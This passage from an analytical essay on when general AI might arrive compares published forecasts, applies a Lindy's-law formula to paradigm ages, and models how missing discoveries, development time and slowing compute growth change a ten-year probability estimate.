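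These are serious problems for a plan that relies only on scaling. But the essay also claims that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and the 2026 proofs have made that claim out of date. The essay admits that nobody knows when researchers will solve problems such as learning from video, which is hard to reconcile with being 99.9% sure that it won't happen within seven years.

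| Forecaster | What is missing | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | A better general way of learning | 5 to 20 years from 2025 |
| Ruthenis | A few major insights | 5 to 15 years from 2025 |
| Patel | Continual learning, then probably other abilities | 10 to 20 years from 2025 |
| Sutton | Continual learning from experience | Even odds by 2040 |
| Benson-Tilsen | Several algorithmic ideas | Spread widely, with under 4% by 2030 from current laboratory work |
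| *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* | Fast learning from little data | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |

All six expect to need something new, yet the first four would not be surprised if general AI arrived in the 2030s.

### Alexander's estimate from the age of a paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to forecasts that general AI is far off. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become general AI, and asks how different the successor would have to be. He treats AI methods as a family tree. If general AI uses deep learning but not transformers, it would branch off from today's models between 2010 and 2017. Researchers would then need an advance about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning itself.

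He uses Lindy's law to estimate how long that would take. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. The formula behind his figures follows from one assumption.

Let *t* be the current age of a paradigm and *T* its total lifetime before a successor appears. Assume that today is equally likely to fall at any point in that lifetime. The fraction *t*/*T* is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor appears within *x* years if *T* is at most *t* + *x*, which means that *t*/*T* is at least *t*/(*t* + *x*). The probability of this is

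1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*) = *x*/(*t* + *x*)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of a successor within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, and the chance within nine years is 50%. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

With *t* = 9, the same formula also gives a 23% chance that no successor appears for 30 years and a 10% chance that none appears for 81. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the formula implies because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will increasingly help them.

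The result depends heavily on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 | 14% |
| Research on catastrophic forgetting, about 1990 | 36 | 12 | 22% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 | 38% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 | 53% |
| Reasoning at answer time, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 83% |

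Alexander does not give the 1990 date, but it may be the fairest choice for someone who thinks continual learning is the obstacle. That person is waiting for researchers to solve a particular problem, so the relevant age is how long they have worked on it without success. The age of the transformer indicates how soon another advance of that size might arrive, but the next advance may solve a different problem.

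Alexander also chose the landmarks in hindsight. His list has a 43-year gap between multilayer networks and deep learning, but adding convolution, backpropagation and the LSTM would break it up. A stricter list might leave out training on human judgements or reasoning at answer time. People also ask about the transformer's successor because the transformer has been so successful, so today is not a random moment in its history.

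Alexander and Benson-Tilsen both start from ignorance about when the next idea will come. They disagree mainly about how many ideas are needed and how to choose the starting date. Even the 1967 date makes the most extreme forecast hard to defend. Counting from 1967, the chance in 2025 of a new paradigm within seven years was 7/65, or 11%. To get down to about 0.1%, a forecaster would have to require three independent advances, each with an 11% chance.

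### Are the ideas already lying around?

Alexander expects that if scaling stops working, laboratories will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have "lying around". The history of AI partly supports him. Convolution was published 32 years before AlexNet, and the parts of reasoning models existed before OpenAI combined them. But Monte Carlo tree search had not been invented when Deep Blue won in 1997, and Go programmers had to wait nine years for it.

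Sutskever told Patel that scaling had drawn everyone into the same work, and that there are now more companies than ideas. In the 1990s, he said, researchers had good ideas but not enough compute to show they worked. He thinks there is now enough compute to test most ideas. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's.

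Patel objected that people trusted the transformer only after it had succeeded at increasingly large scales. A laboratory with fifty promising ideas still needs a way to tell which is the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI has enough compute, though not the most, to convince itself and others that an idea works. He may be too confident, because some designs can perform better or worse at large scale than small tests suggest.

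Investors are now paying for this search. SSI has raised $3 billion. Patel cites estimates that a company such as OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, but Sutskever argues that large companies divide that money among many products and kinds of data. Established companies also support work on world models. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build very large ones, according to Transformer.

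The money now going into neglected ideas weakens forecasts that assume the neglect will continue. An idea that nobody worked on for thirty years may develop much faster once several well-funded teams are trying it. Money will help less if Benson-Tilsen is right that the missing ideas need years of thought by unusually original people, because it can't produce those people quickly. Alexander's "few months" seems too short for anything more than combining known parts, but needing a new idea doesn't by itself imply a wait of decades.

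### A ten-year forecast

To see how much each of these disagreements matters, suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability of general AI within ten years and makes the following assumptions.

- There is a 50% chance that current methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough.
- If they are enough, there is a 70% chance that general AI arrives within ten years.
- If they are not enough, general AI needs one discovery and then two years of development.

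The discovery must come within eight years to leave time for development. With the transformer's age in Alexander's formula, the chance of that is 8/17, or 47%. The total is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.59

or about 59%. If general AI instead needs three independent discoveries, all three must come within eight years. The chance of that is 0.47³, or 10%, and the total falls to about 40%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the next table changes them while keeping the others as they were.

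| Change | Chance of general AI within 10 years |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 80% chance that current methods are enough | 65% |
| Five years of development instead of two | 53% |
| Clock starts with deep learning in 2010 | 52% |
| Only a 50% chance that the discovery is the right one | 47% |
| Current methods certainly not enough | 47% |
| Clock starts with research on forgetting in 1990 | 44% |
| Three independent discoveries | 40% |
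| Current methods certainly not enough, and three independent discoveries | 10% |

Someone who is certain that language models are a dead end still gets a forecast of 47% if one discovery would fix the problem, only 12 percentage points below the original. Requiring two more discoveries lowers the forecast to 10%, and also counting from 1990 lowers it to below 1%. A long forecast therefore depends much more on the number and difficulty of the missing ideas than on whether scaling is enough.

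The discoveries might not be independent. If AI systems begin to speed up research, or if one insight makes the next easier, several could arrive close together, and the total would be between 40% and 59%. If each discovery can only come after the one before it, the total would be lower than 40%. It can't fall below 35%, because there is a 35% chance that current methods are enough.

### How quickly a new method would spread

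The two-year allowance for development is shorter than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of those five years went into scaling up, and that companies have now done this. A laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could test it at large scale on computers it already had.

Reasoning models are the best recent example of how rivals can benefit from knowing that a method works. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, even though OpenAI had not published its method in detail. Sutskever expects the same if somebody builds a system that learns like a person. He told Patel that rivals won't know how it works, but will know that something different is possible and try to work it out.

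Reasoning was an especially easy method to copy, however, because developers could add it to language models they already had. A replacement for the transformer might need training from scratch, different chips, or experience that takes time to collect. It may also perform worse before it performs better, as Javed warns about new approaches.

Patel expects continual learning to develop more slowly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares it to learning from context, which GPT-3 did impressively in 2020 but which developers are still improving. He thinks that laboratories will soon release something they call continual learning and that others will copy it, but that reaching human level may take another 5 to 10 years. If development takes seven and a half years instead of two, the example forecast falls from 59% to 46%.

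Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might be used in AI, expects the opposite. He thinks human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning method that researchers have not yet found, and that AI based on it could advance abruptly once they do. By a rough estimate, a person's brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and that much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025. If a new method used compute as efficiently as a brain does, many companies could afford to train an AI with it. Such estimates are very uncertain, though, and Sutskever thinks neurons may do more computation than people assume.

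Even if Byrnes is right, his view raises the example forecast only slightly. With no development time, the chance of a discovery within ten years is 10/19, and the total rises from 59% to 61%. His view has a larger effect on how much warning people would get. If progress on a new method looks unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that general AI is far away. The transformer's advantage, however, was measurable in small models and grew with scale, so past experience favours Patel's more gradual picture.

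Some people expect a further delay because companies are slow to adopt new technology. Patel quotes Byrnes's answer that skilled, experienced immigrants find work quickly in a new country, and that a general AI could do the same. In any case, slow adoption would delay the economic effects of general AI, not its invention.

### If compute growth slows

The argument against waiting depends on compute continuing to grow, and its recent pace can't last much longer. Epoch AI reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion in four years.

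In his debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski cites an analysis by Vladimir Nesov and concludes that growth in investment can't continue beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens, and may falter after 2028. Very high AI revenue could postpone the slowdown, but probably not by many years, because each further tenfold increase requires ten times as much money. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus already costs about $45 billion.

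If training budgets stopped growing, compute would increase only as fast as chips became cheaper. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, that would be about 1.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold recently. Compute growth would then take about 14 years, instead of less than four, to make up for a missing ingredient as valuable as the transformer.

Some projections for particular methods are even less favourable. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that if developers scaled up reinforcement learning for language models by the same factor again, it would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The calculation is a good reason not to expect such growth, but it assumes the method stays the same. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 took far less electricity, so developers evidently had other ways to improve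 their models.

Demski therefore forecasts that general AI will either arrive by about 2030, while compute is still growing quickly, or become much less likely to arrive in any given year after that. If it has not arrived by then, that would also be evidence that current methods are not enough. Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 50% chance of being enough and thinks that, if they are, there is a 50% chance of general AI by 2031. If 2031 passes without it, the probability that current methods are enough should fall to 0.25/0.75, or 33%. The forecast would then depend more on a new idea, just as the growth in compute that helps researchers test and develop such ideas was slowing.
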